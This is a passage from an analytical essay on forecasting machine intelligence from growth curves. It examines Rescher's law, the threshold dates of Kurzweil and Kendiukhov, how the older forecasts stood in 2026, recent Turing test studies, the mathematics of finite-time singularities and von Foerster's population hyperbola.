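The graph shows dates, not amounts of information. Coren infers that information is what is growing because the most recent events involve speech, writing and computing, but he concedes that no generally useful definition of information covers all the stages. He also admits to some "culling" of the data, and considers it a strength that his theory, not a prior bias, guided the choice of events. It looks more like a weakness, since data selected using a theory will usually fit it. Six of the 13 events are nested categories in the classification of a single species,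 and a genus cannot be older than the family that contains it. Choosing humans as the end point therefore builds in much of the pattern. The date of 2135 depends only on the two events that didn't fit.

The derivation also contains an error. In Coren's model, each stage raises the limit to growth by a factor R. In his appendix, he first finds that interval k + 1 is shorter than interval k by a factor of R to the power k, so the intervals shrink faster at every step. He then adds them up as though each were shorter than the last by the same factor R. Without this error, his equation would give a curve instead of a straight line. Coren says the line can stand as a purely empirical result, but then it is only as reliable as his list of events.

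### If information doubles, does knowledge double?

Even a perfect measurement of k would describe information, and forecasts of machine intelligence need knowledge. Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher, argued in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress* that the number of first-rate findings grows only as the logarithm of the total effort or output. He returned to the subject in *Epistemetrics* (2006), where he named the rule after the historian Edward Gibbon. If F is the number of first-rate findings, and a and b are constants, the law is

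F = a·ln I + b

When information grows exponentially, I = I₀·e^(kt), and therefore

F = a·ln I₀ + b + ak·t

Only the last term changes with time, so F rises by the same amount, ak, every year. First-rate findings therefore grow linearly when information grows exponentially. Over 150 years, Price's literature doubles ten times and grows a thousandfold, but each doubling adds only the same number of first-rate findings.

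It is easy to confuse this law with a milder one. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that doubling our knowledge requires four times as much information. This is true if knowledge grows as the square root of information, not as its logarithm. The square-root rule has also circulated under Rescher's name, since a dictionary of bibliometrics that Furner (2002), in *Rousseau's law*, quotes cites the 1978 book for it. The two rules have very different consequences. If F is proportional to √I, then

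F = F₀·e^(kt/2)

where F₀ is the number at time zero. This is still exponential growth, with a doubling time twice as long. A literature that doubles every 15 years would then bring a doubling of first-rate findings every 30.

### The evidence for the logarithm

Rescher inferred his logarithmic law from the observation that first-rate discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt explains in an essay on returns to research. The algebra above reverses this reasoning, so the linear growth it predicts cannot count as new evidence for the law.

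Rescher's reviewer repeats a common estimate that 80 percent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years, that is the share who would have entered science in the past 35 years. Yet by Rescher's count, this growth has only kept the rate of major innovation about constant.

Cotton-Barratt reached the same law, before he knew of Rescher's work, by considering fields with many separate problems that differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose, for example, that as many problems cost between $1 million and $10 million to solve as between $10 million and $100 million. If researchers solve the cheapest first, each tenfold increase in resources brings roughly the same number of new solutions. He expects better returns when a field is young and worse returns when it is nearly exhausted. His main example is medicine. The number of new drugs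 approved each year in the United States stayed about the same for decades, so total approvals grew roughly linearly, while spending on drug research grew exponentially. He notes that a shortage of easy discoveries may not fully explain this pattern.

Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested Rescher's law more directly in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The logarithm in Rescher's law fitted mature fields, but the square root fitted better in their early phases, and returns fluctuated strongly between periods. When Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in the mathematics of that century instead of leading mathematicians, he found constant or even increasing returns, which contradict the law.

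### What counts as first-rate?

A count of great discoveries depends on who decides which ones are great. Rescher proposed to measure a finding's importance by the space it would take up in an ideal textbook, and to estimate this partly from how often others cite it. The reviewer objects that scientists cite work for many reasons, including to discredit a current fad. He or she adds that nobody can write the ideal textbook without first judging what is important. The reviewer also criticizes Rescher for using several definitions of knowledge, among them "high quality information" and "adequate understanding", which need not grow at the same rate.

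The way important findings are identified could also make their growth look linear when it isn't. Rescher remarks that important findings are the ones that win prizes and fill histories of science. But a committee that awards one prize a year will produce a linear series of prizewinning discoveries, however many others deserved it. A historian who gives each century a chapter of similar length will do much the same. Recent work is also undercounted, because people often recognize a discovery's importance only decades later. One reader made this point in reply to *Information theory and FOOM*, a forum post about how fast AI might improve. The post itself estimates, from its writer's personal impression, that important knowledge grew slowly but exponentially between 1600 and 1940, doubling every 50 to 100 years.

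In *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*, Fanelli (2019) suggests measuring knowledge by how much a theory compresses the information in the facts it explains, rather than by votes on importance. A short law that replaces a long table of observations therefore scores highly. But the measure applies to a particular system of facts and explanations, so it does not yet give a total for a whole society that could be tracked over time.

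### Lesser findings also add capability

Even if Rescher is right about first-rate findings, forecasts depend on knowledge in a broader sense, which also includes things like a slightly better solder or a faster sorting routine. Rescher himself calls it "something of an oversimplification" to equate knowledge with first-rate information, because findings vary in importance.

Small findings can add more to knowledge than great ones if there are enough of them. Suppose a field produces one first-rate finding a year and 1,000 lesser ones, each worth a ten-thousandth as much. At first, the lesser findings together add a tenth as much as the first-rate one. If their yearly number doubles every 15 years while the field still produces one first-rate finding a year, they will add about as much as the first-rate one after 50 years and about ten times as much after 100. Total knowledge will then grow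 exponentially, even though the number of first-rate findings per year stays constant.

This conclusion fails if the average lesser finding loses value as fast as the number of findings grows. There are signs of such a loss. Bornmann and Mutz mention the "least publishable unit", the smallest result that a journal will accept, and the practice of splitting one study into several papers. They doubt that "actionable knowledge" grows as fast as the number of publications. Nobody has measured how quickly the average value falls, so the growth of knowledge could lie anywhere between a straight line and the exponential growth of the literature. The economist Tyler Cowen (2019) surveys the evidence on scientific progress and finds that many measures of progress per person are slowing down while total progress is mostly doing well. His finding is inconsistent with a fall in the yearly total, but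 it is compatible with any rate of growth in this range.

Linear knowledge would not prevent exponential growth in computing power, however, as Moravec's model of people working without help from computers has already shown. Cotton-Barratt uses the logarithmic law to explain why the cost of a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles, and he treats Moore's law as one example. Like Moravec, he assumes that independent breakthroughs multiply. If every finding multiplies computing power by the same factor, then V = exp(cF), where c is a constant. Putting in Rescher's law gives

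V = e^(bc)·I^(ac)

Computing power V is now a power of information I, with exponent ac, so when I grows exponentially at the rate k, V grows exponentially at the rate ack. A forecaster can therefore accept Rescher's law and still expect computers to improve exponentially, if innovations are as independent as Moravec first assumed.

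## How is a date for machine intelligence read off the curve, and how have such dates fared?

The best-known forecasters of machine intelligence worked with computing power because its growth can be measured from price lists, whereas nobody has managed to measure the growth of knowledge. They asked when enough computing power to match a human brain would become affordable. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, lists what such a forecaster has to know: the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware it takes to do what a brain does, and how much anyone would pay for it.

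### Solving for the date

Suppose one dollar buys P operations per second today, and this number doubles every T years. A buyer who spends M dollars t years from now gets M·P·2^(t/T) operations per second. If machine intelligence needs B operations per second, the forecaster sets the two equal and solves for t:

t = T·log₂(B / MP)

If the budget buys a thousandth of the computing power needed, about ten doublings remain, because the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10. At 18 months per doubling, they take about 15 years.

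Kurzweil's version is slightly more complicated because his doubling time shrinks. Let S be the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, and x the number of centuries since 1900. The curve he fitted to the machines of the twentieth century is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^x − 11

He put the capacity of one human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so he needed the year in which log₁₀ S reaches 16. That requires 3.4^x = 4.5, which gives x = 1.23, or the year 2023. The other dates in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* come from the same curve. One cent buys a brain's worth of computing around 2037. He counted the human race as ten billion brains, which need 10²⁶ calculations per second, and $1,000 buys that much around 2049. The doubling time falls along the curve from about 14 months in 2005 to 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049.

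The figure for the brain comes from multiplying rough estimates. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, which he thought enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹. Moravec's estimate, which Grace quotes, is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The highest of these figures is 100,000 times the lowest.

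Kurzweil reached 2045, the year he is best known for, by a different argument, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. He expected that in the early 2030s the world would produce about as much computing power each year as all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, yearly production would be a billion times greater, which he considered disruptive enough to call the singularity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billion is the right number, or why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. The objection matters because the choice of a billion accounts for the entire gap between the early 2030s and 2045.

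### Why the dates look robust

Suppose the forecaster has the brain wrong, and machine intelligence really needs F times as much computing power as assumed. Replacing B with FB in the formula for t adds a single term:

delay = T·log₂ F

A large error in the threshold thus becomes a modest error in the date.

| Threshold too low by a factor of | Delay if the doubling time is 1 year | Delay if the doubling time is 2 years |
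|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 million | 20 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion | 30 years | 60 years |

Kurzweil used this argument at a panel discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay his date by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen years, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six. These figures imply a doubling time of ten to eleven months. His published dates were also insensitive to the threshold. In 2001 he gave 2023, 2037 and 2049, and in 2005 he gave the same dates, although he had halved the threshold in between.

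The arithmetic is right, but it covers only errors in B, P and M, which are inside the logarithm. The doubling time T is outside it and multiplies the whole wait. Between 2005 and 2023, Kurzweil's curve rises about 220,000-fold, or nearly 18 doublings. These take about 18 years if the doubling time is one year and about 36 if it is two. Doubling T therefore shifts the date as much as a 220,000-fold error in the threshold, and it is a much easier mistake to make.

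The formula also assumes that the curve continues for as long as the forecaster needs. Vernor Vinge doubted this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that popularized the term. He described a workshop held in August 1992, where a minority of participants thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware would catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might be ten orders of magnitude short. By the error formula, the gap between the two minorities amounts to 35 years at a doubling time of 18 months. But Vinge wrote that if the second minority was right, there might never be a singularity, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips and the hardware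 curves would level off in the early 2000s.

If researchers have enough hardware but lack the right methods, no value of F would correct the forecast, because no amount of extra computing power makes up for not knowing how to use it. The delay then depends on how long they take to find those methods, which can't be read off the hardware curve. Kurzweil accepted in 2001 that brain-level hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". Vinge thought that writing the software would probably involve many false starts, so intelligent machines would come only after hardware had well overtaken the brain.

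Kurzweil answered that the software had its own exponential curve. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain-scan databases both double every year, and working models of the brain follow closely behind the data. Engineers could then copy the brain's methods by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never measured this progress in years remaining or compared it with the hardware curve, so nothing in the argument ensures that the software would be ready in time. He also had no threshold for the software. Nobody knew how many gigabytes of brain scans would be needed to understand the brain, so he could not calculate a date from the growth rate alone.

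### A date from processor performance and self-improvement

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, combined the threshold method with the idea that AI will take over its own design. He took processor performance as the measure of AI, while admitting that such measures are only correlates of intelligence. Let A be the level of AI, starting at 1, and H the level of its human engineers on the same scale. As long as humans do the engineering,

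dA/dt = kHA

This is ordinary exponential growth at the rate kH. Once A reaches H, AI makes the better engineer and replaces humans in the equation:

dA/dt = kA²

Processor performance doubles every 18 months in the data that Kendiukhov used, so kH is about 0.46 a year. For H he compared Summit, then one of the fastest supercomputers, at 10¹⁷ operations per second, with a median estimate of 10¹⁹ for the brain. Humans were therefore ahead by a factor of 100. AI needs ln 100 / 0.46, or about ten years, to close that gap. The solution of the second equation, with time now counted from the moment of parity, is

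A = 1 / (1/H − kt)

which becomes infinite when t = 1/(kH), about 2.2 years later. The total is 12 years from 2019, and Kendiukhov puts the singularity at around 2030.

He claims that each order of magnitude of error in the human lead moves this date by less than five years, and that even a 100,000-fold error moves it by less than 25. Both figures follow from the error formula with T at 18 months. The self-improving phase contributes very little to the result, adding a constant 2.2 years to the threshold date. He obtains k by dividing the observed growth rate by H, so H cancels out of 1/(kH), and the phase lasts just as long whether humans begin 100 times or a million times ahead.

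The brain estimates that Kendiukhov cites run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, a range of more than 11 orders of magnitude, so small errors per order of magnitude can still add up. With the lowest estimate, Summit had already overtaken the brain before his starting date, and with the highest, the singularity moves to about 2061. His inputs are also mismatched, because he takes the starting level from a very large machine and the growth rate from processors, although the size of the largest machines depends on budgets as well as chips.

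Kendiukhov treats his date as a lower bound. He writes that the human lead is probably larger than 100, and that equal computing power would not automatically bring equal intelligence. AI's growth may also respond less than proportionally to the intelligence of its engineer, though he concedes that past growth cannot settle this point, just as it cannot test Kurzweil's model. Random fluctuations can also delay the singularity. In one set of simulations, it came after anywhere from 25 to 200 periods, and in some runs it never came, whereas the same equation without randomness gives a singularity after 25 periods.

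By his numbers, AI should be at about a third of the human level in late 2026. It is hard to think of an observation that would confirm or refute this. That difficulty is a more basic weakness than any error in the inputs.

### The old dates in late 2026

Some of the older forecasts have now come due.

| Forecast | Date given | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Wrong |
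| Vinge: intelligence greater than human | 2005–2030 | Still open |
| Kurzweil: one brain's computing power for $1,000 | About 2023 | Missed by a factor of about 140 |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Passed in short text versions; his own stricter version is still open |
| Kendiukhov: singularity | About 2030 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil: singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |
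| Kurzweil: all human brains' computing power for $1,000 | About 2049 | Not yet due |

Vinge based his forecast largely on the trend in computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising AI within thirty years. It did not arrive before 2005, but a 25-year window is not a demanding test, and whether he was right will depend on what counts as greater-than-human intelligence. His description of what failure would look like was more specific, and so far it has not come true, because hardware performance did not level off in the early 2000s.

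Kurzweil's price forecast for 2023 is the easiest of these to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, divided the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. In early 2023, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second (the number of operations per second times the number of bits in each). $1,000 therefore bought about 7 × 10¹³ 8-bit operations per second, or about 1/140 of Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain.

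Counting 16-bit operations doubles the shortfall, and counting 4-bit operations halves it. Using 2005 dollars would narrow it by less than a factor of two. Epoch AI uses peak performance from specification sheets and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer, so the true shortfall is probably larger. None of these adjustments comes close to a factor of 140. Performance per dollar has been doubling every 1.7 years, and if that continues, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ operations per second in about 2035, twelve years later than forecast. Moravec's estimate for the brain, a hundred times lower, was already within reach of $1,000 by the end of 2025.

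Kurzweil's forecast went wrong mainly on the doubling time, which his curve requires to be under a year by now. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an earlier study of the type of chip that most AI systems run on, found a doubling time of 2.46 years for all graphics processors and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Kurzweil's own later figures show faster growth but still fall short of the curve. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, and puts the current doubling time at about sixteen months. The 2005 curve required a 220,000-fold rise by 2023, about twenty times as much. A steady sixteen months is also longer than the one year he had reported for the end of the 1990s, whereas a double exponential predicts that the doubling time will shrink. He nevertheless concludes that the world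 is on schedule, and keeps both 2029 and 2045.

### Have machines passed the Turing test?

Kurzweil tied human-level AI to the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would pass by 2029. He then bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that one would. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains the rules of the bet.

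The strongest result so far comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). In the study, 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online held two text conversations at once, one with a human and one with a machine, and after five minutes decided which partner was human. The judges chose OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 over the actual human 73 percent of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 percent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time, which shows that they could recognize a weak imitation.

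Both language models were told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without this persona they won only 36 and 38 percent of their games, and the students could tell them from humans. The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent. They did best when they wrote something strange or tried to make the model abandon its instructions, but few of them did so. The experiment therefore measured how well a model can pass for an ordinary person in casual conversation. This is an achievement, and Jones and Bergen report that no system had managed it before in the three-party form of the test. The result is weaker evidence that the models have the range of abilities Turing had in mind.

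Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish because the researchers expected a smaller language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges identified the machine correctly in 17 of 36 games and wrongly in 16, and the model met the passing criterion the researchers had set in advance. With so few games, the judges' true success rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 64 percent. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which each participant judged whether the others were human or machine. Participants sometimes took models for people, but human traits remained partly recognizable. Speech is harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners classified 73 percent of spoken dialogues correctly, and 84 percent of those in which one speaker was a machine.

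Kurzweil does not claim that any of this wins the bet, whose rules he describes in his 2024 book as much more difficult than other versions of the test. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, asks whether a machine will pass under those rules in time. In October 2025 the site's users put the chance at 85 percent. Their median date for a machine passing a long test with well-informed, adversarial judges was May 2029. If they are right, Kurzweil's forecast, made thirty years in advance, will be correct almost to the year.

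### Right date, wrong mechanism

Such a success would be weaker evidence for the law of accelerating returns than it seems. Kurzweil based his 2029 date on cheap hardware and software copied from the brain. The hardware is about twelve years behind his schedule, and the machines that passed the tests of 2025 and 2026 are language models, not products of brain scans. As Jones and Bergen explain, these models learn from statistical patterns in language and from feedback on their answers.

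He deserves some credit on the second part. His 2001 essay predicted that computers would learn to read in the 2010s and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature, which fairly describes how developers train language models. But he presented this as one of several routes, and called copying the brain's design the most compelling.

The sequence of events also suggests that hardware was not the deciding factor. By Kendiukhov's figure, Summit had ten times the capacity Kurzweil estimated for the human brain in 2019, yet no program on any machine could then pass a three-party Turing test. For years after the largest computers crossed Kurzweil's threshold of 10¹⁶, no such program appeared. A defender could reply that the threshold was in the wrong place because it counts the computing power needed to run a mind but not to train one. That is probably correct, but it means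 that the date never depended on reaching 10¹⁶.

Kurzweil's budget of $1,000 was also wrong. At early 2023 prices, the computing power he equated with one human brain cost about $140,000, which is a lot for a home computer and very little for an AI company. In Epoch AI's data, buyers spent less than $4 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending rose about 16-fold while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so most of the growth in the computing power sold came from larger budgets. Kurzweil expected spending to grow, but his date for a $1,000 brain depends only on price. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, one reason will be that companies spent far more on hardware than he assumed, even though it improved much less than he expected.

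A forecast can thus be right because two errors cancel. One cannot tell from the date alone whether this happened, but the mechanism behind a forecast usually implies other predictions, such as prices, that can be checked earlier and more often. Kurzweil's record on these is worse than his record on the date for which he may become famous.

### Forecasts from 2026

Current forecasts vary widely in how much they depend on extrapolated growth. Those of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, depend on it heavily. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. This is the threshold method with a better quantity, since completing tasks is closer to intelligence than operations per second. The dates also look even less sensitive to errors in the threshold than Kurzweil's did,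 because at that rate a thousandfold error in the required task length shifts the date by less than four years. But the wait is still proportional to the doubling time, which forecasters have to estimate from only a few years of data.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel for its judgments instead. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median forecast is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. Panelists may well extrapolate trends themselves, but the published median has no growth rate or threshold that a critic could test separately. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the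 first general AI system, also without a growth rate or threshold to test.

Much of the spread between 2028 and 2050 probably comes from the choice of threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is far more than holding a conversation or doing well on a set of tests. In Kurzweil's method, a higher threshold delayed the date by only a few years, because the same hardware curve would still reach it. No such curve exists for a definition that covers every occupation, so nobody can calculate how many doublings separate it from weaker definitions.

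## When does the equation predict infinite growth at a finite date?

An exponential curve gives a date for machine intelligence only after the forecaster chooses a threshold. Other growth equations seem not to need one, because their solutions become infinite at a definite date. Kendiukhov's model of self-improving AI uses such an equation, as do some of Moravec's models. A small change to the basic equation is enough to produce this behaviour.

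### The exponent r

Let knowledge grow at a rate proportional to a power of itself:

dW/dt = k·W^r

The exponent r determines how much faster new knowledge arrives as existing knowledge grows. Doubling W multiplies the yearly addition by 2^r, so the addition doubles if r is 1, quadruples if r is 2, and rises by 41 percent if r is 1/2.

If r is not 1, dividing by W^r and integrating gives

W^(1−r) = W₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt

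When r is below 1, W grows roughly as the power 1/(1 − r) of time, so it grows linearly for r = 0, as the square of time for r = 1/2 and as the tenth power for r = 0.9. All these curves are finite at every date, and any growing exponential eventually overtakes them. When r is exactly 1, W grows exponentially.

When r is above 1, the left side is 1 divided by W^(r−1), and the right side falls steadily with time. W becomes infinite when the right side reaches zero, which happens at

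t* = 1 / ((r − 1)·k·W₀^(r−1))

The growth rate at any moment is (dW/dt)/W, or k·W^(r−1). Writing g for its value at the start turns the formula into

t* = 1 / ((r − 1)·g)

The forecaster therefore needs only the present growth rate and the exponent. The unit of knowledge cancels out, and no threshold is needed. The table applies the formula to a stock of knowledge that initially grows at 5 percent a year.

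| r | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Size after 19 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.18 | Never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.59 | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 200 years |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 3.63 | 40 years |
| 2 | 2.00 | 20 | 20 years |

After ten years, the curve for r = 1.1 is only about 1 percent above the exponential, and few historical records are accurate enough to tell the two apart. But a forecaster who measures r as 1.1, with an error of 0.1 either way, can say only that growth will become infinite in 100 years at the earliest, and possibly never. Large errors in the threshold have little effect on an exponential forecast, which is sensitive to the doubling time. The forecast date of infinite growth is sensitive to r, especially when r is close to 1.

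### A test for any growth law

Growth need not follow a power of W. Suppose that dW/dt = f(W), where f can be any rule that gives the rate of growth for each amount of knowledge. Adding a small amount dW then takes a time of dW/f(W). Summing these times from the starting point to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dW / f(W), from W₀ to ∞

W becomes infinite at the date given by the integral if the integral converges, and otherwise never does. Ord adds the condition that f must stay positive as W grows, since growth stops wherever f falls to zero. For f = k·W^r, the integral converges exactly when r is greater than 1.

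Growth can be faster than exponential and still be finite at every date. The double exponential, which comes from f = W·ln W, is an example. Its relative growth rate is ln W, which eventually exceeds any constant, so W grows faster than every exponential. But the time W takes to reach a given size is found by integrating 1/(W·ln W), and the integral, ln(ln W), rises very slowly but without limit. If W starts at 2.718, it reaches 1 followed by a hundred zeros after 5.4 units of time, and 1 followed by a million zeros after 14.7.

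The test depends on f at every size up to infinity, but data always cover a limited range. Ord concludes that measuring an exponent above 1 over some range is evidence for a coming singularity but cannot confirm it, and that an exponent below 1 cannot rule one out, because growth could speed up later. In his example, an AI system improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, the system would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, although many people would call such growth hyperbolic.

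### Moravec's search for the border

Moravec came upon this border in 1999 without having the general test. His model in which computing power grows as the square of knowledge, with a constant human contribution added, is

dW/dt = 1 + W²

If W starts at zero, the solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. The integral test gives the same date, since the integral of 1/(1 + W²) from zero to infinity is π/2. The infinity therefore had to appear at some exponent between 1 and 2, but Moravec could not solve the equations for exponents in that range. He guessed that there would be "non-computably rapid growth" just before it appeared.

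In 2003 he replaced these notes with simpler ones. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, started W at 1 with a growth rate of 1, and obtained

W = (n / (n − t))^n

This solution becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 means n = 1, and an exponent of 1.1 means n = 10. As the exponent approaches 1, the singularity moves further into the future but, as Moravec remarks, it never goes away. The solution becomes e^t only when the exponent is exactly 1. Every exponent above 1 produces an infinity, so there is no strange region between 1 and 2.

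To get growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite at a finite date, Moravec had to multiply W by a factor that rises more slowly than any power of W. His factor 1 + ln W gives a double exponential. Raising it to a power even slightly above 1 makes growth infinite at a finite date again. Leaving it alone and multiplying by a further factor, the logarithm of a logarithm, gives a triple exponential, and more such factors continue the pattern. Moravec wondered what the endless product of these factors might be, and imagined a function barely faster than linear and only just short of a singularity.

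The endless product is infinite for every W above 1, because the factors approach 1 too slowly. No function can mark the border between growth laws that pass the test and those that fail it. If f fails the test and F(W) is the time needed to reach size W, then multiplying f by F gives a faster growth law, for which the integral is ln F. Since ln F also grows without limit, the new law fails the test too, and one can repeat the step forever.

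Real systems may not grow in this narrow zone. Ord thinks W·ln W is plausible if W counts AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number. He adds that almost any tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push growth out of the zone. However, he finds that the zone widens greatly if each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

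The best-known hyperbola fitted to historical data describes world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published in *Science* a formula that predicted the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his students argued that human beings are different, since they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population would then be better at overcoming natural hazards, and its growth rate would rise with its size. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that the best fit was

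N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is the solution of the power equation with r at about 2. On such a curve, the growth rate is roughly 1 divided by the number of years left, so it should have been 1.5 percent in 1960, 3 percent in 1993 and 10 percent in 2017. The fit put a margin of 5.5 years on either side of the date. The choice of day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains.

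Population eventually diverged from the curve, but writers disagree about when. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the divergence from the 1960s, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence became evident from the late 1970s. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts it around 1993, and Yakovenko puts it after 2000.

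Most of this disagreement disappears if one separates the growth rate from the number of people. The formula required the growth rate to keep rising, but it peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). The population, however, was larger than the formula predicted at the time, and it stayed larger for about thirty years. In 1987 Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday.

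After that, the gap widened fast. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) compares an actual population of about 7.5 billion with the 25 billion that a later version of the hyperbola predicted for the same year. In July 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). Von Foerster's formula gives about 500 billion for that month.

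During the 1970s and 1980s, the formula did better than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK. Yet the law behind it, that growth speeds up as numbers rise, was already failing. A large total responds slowly to changes in its growth rate, so it can keep fitting a curve after the process that produced the fit has ended. Forecasts of machine intelligence face this risk, as do growth rates estimated from the total number of publications.

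### Moving the date

When a hyperbola starts to diverge from the data, one can refit it with a later date for infinite growth. *Hominid evolution* (2010) used 2040, found good agreement with the data before 2000, and reported that no significant deviation from the formula was yet clearly observable. Its formula gives nearly 18 billion people for 2026, more than twice the actual number.

Yakovenko describes an earlier attempt by Johansen and Sornette, who tried three dates, 2030, 2040 and 2050. Each date fitted the population data up to 2000 with a slightly different exponent, equivalent to r values of about 2.14, 1.99 and 1.88. Yakovenko sees these small differences as support for the simple hyperbola. They also show that the data barely constrained the date, since changing r by 0.26 was enough to shift it by twenty years.

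Yakovenko's own study uses population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plots 1/N because a hyperbola with r = 2 then becomes a straight line that falls to zero on the date when N becomes infinite. He finds such a line only between about 1700 and 2000, and it reaches zero in 2030. Population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BC, and between then and 1700 it followed a slower accelerating curve that would have become infinite in 3130.

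A forecaster in 1700 who fitted the right curve to Yakovenko's data would thus have predicted a date eleven centuries later than the one implied by data from the next three hundred years. Von Foerster and his students had claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted their doomsday to within 110 years. The two results are hard to reconcile, and both depend on estimates of early populations that nobody can check against a census. Yakovenko attributes the break around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the exponent stayed about the same while the constant k roughly quadrupled, and nothing in the earlier curve indicated that the change was coming.

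For the years after 2000, he replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The population in July 2026, 8.3 billion, is already higher. He warns that his fit applies to World Bank data, which run slightly below those of the United Nations. But the United Nations expects growth to continue to 10.3 billion in the 2080s, so a formula adjusted to match the latest data can be as unreliable as the one it corrects.

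### Why growth might have been hyperbolic

Von Foerster's coalition against nature was only a sketch of a cause. The economist Michael Kremer worked one out in 1993, in a study of population and technology over the past million years. Sandberg summarizes the model. Let L be population, A technology and Y total output, with

Y = Y₀·(A·L)^(1−α)

where α lies between 0 and 1. Because land is limited, doubling the number of people less than doubles output. Kremer followed Malthus in assuming that population always grows until output per person falls to subsistence level. Y/L is therefore constant, which makes L proportional to A^((1−α)/α). Better technology brings more people instead of richer ones.

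He also assumed that technology improves in proportion both to the number of people, since a larger population has more inventors, and to the technology they can build on:

dA/dt = B·L·A

The growth rate of technology is then B·L. The growth rate of population is (1 − α)/α times as large, which gives

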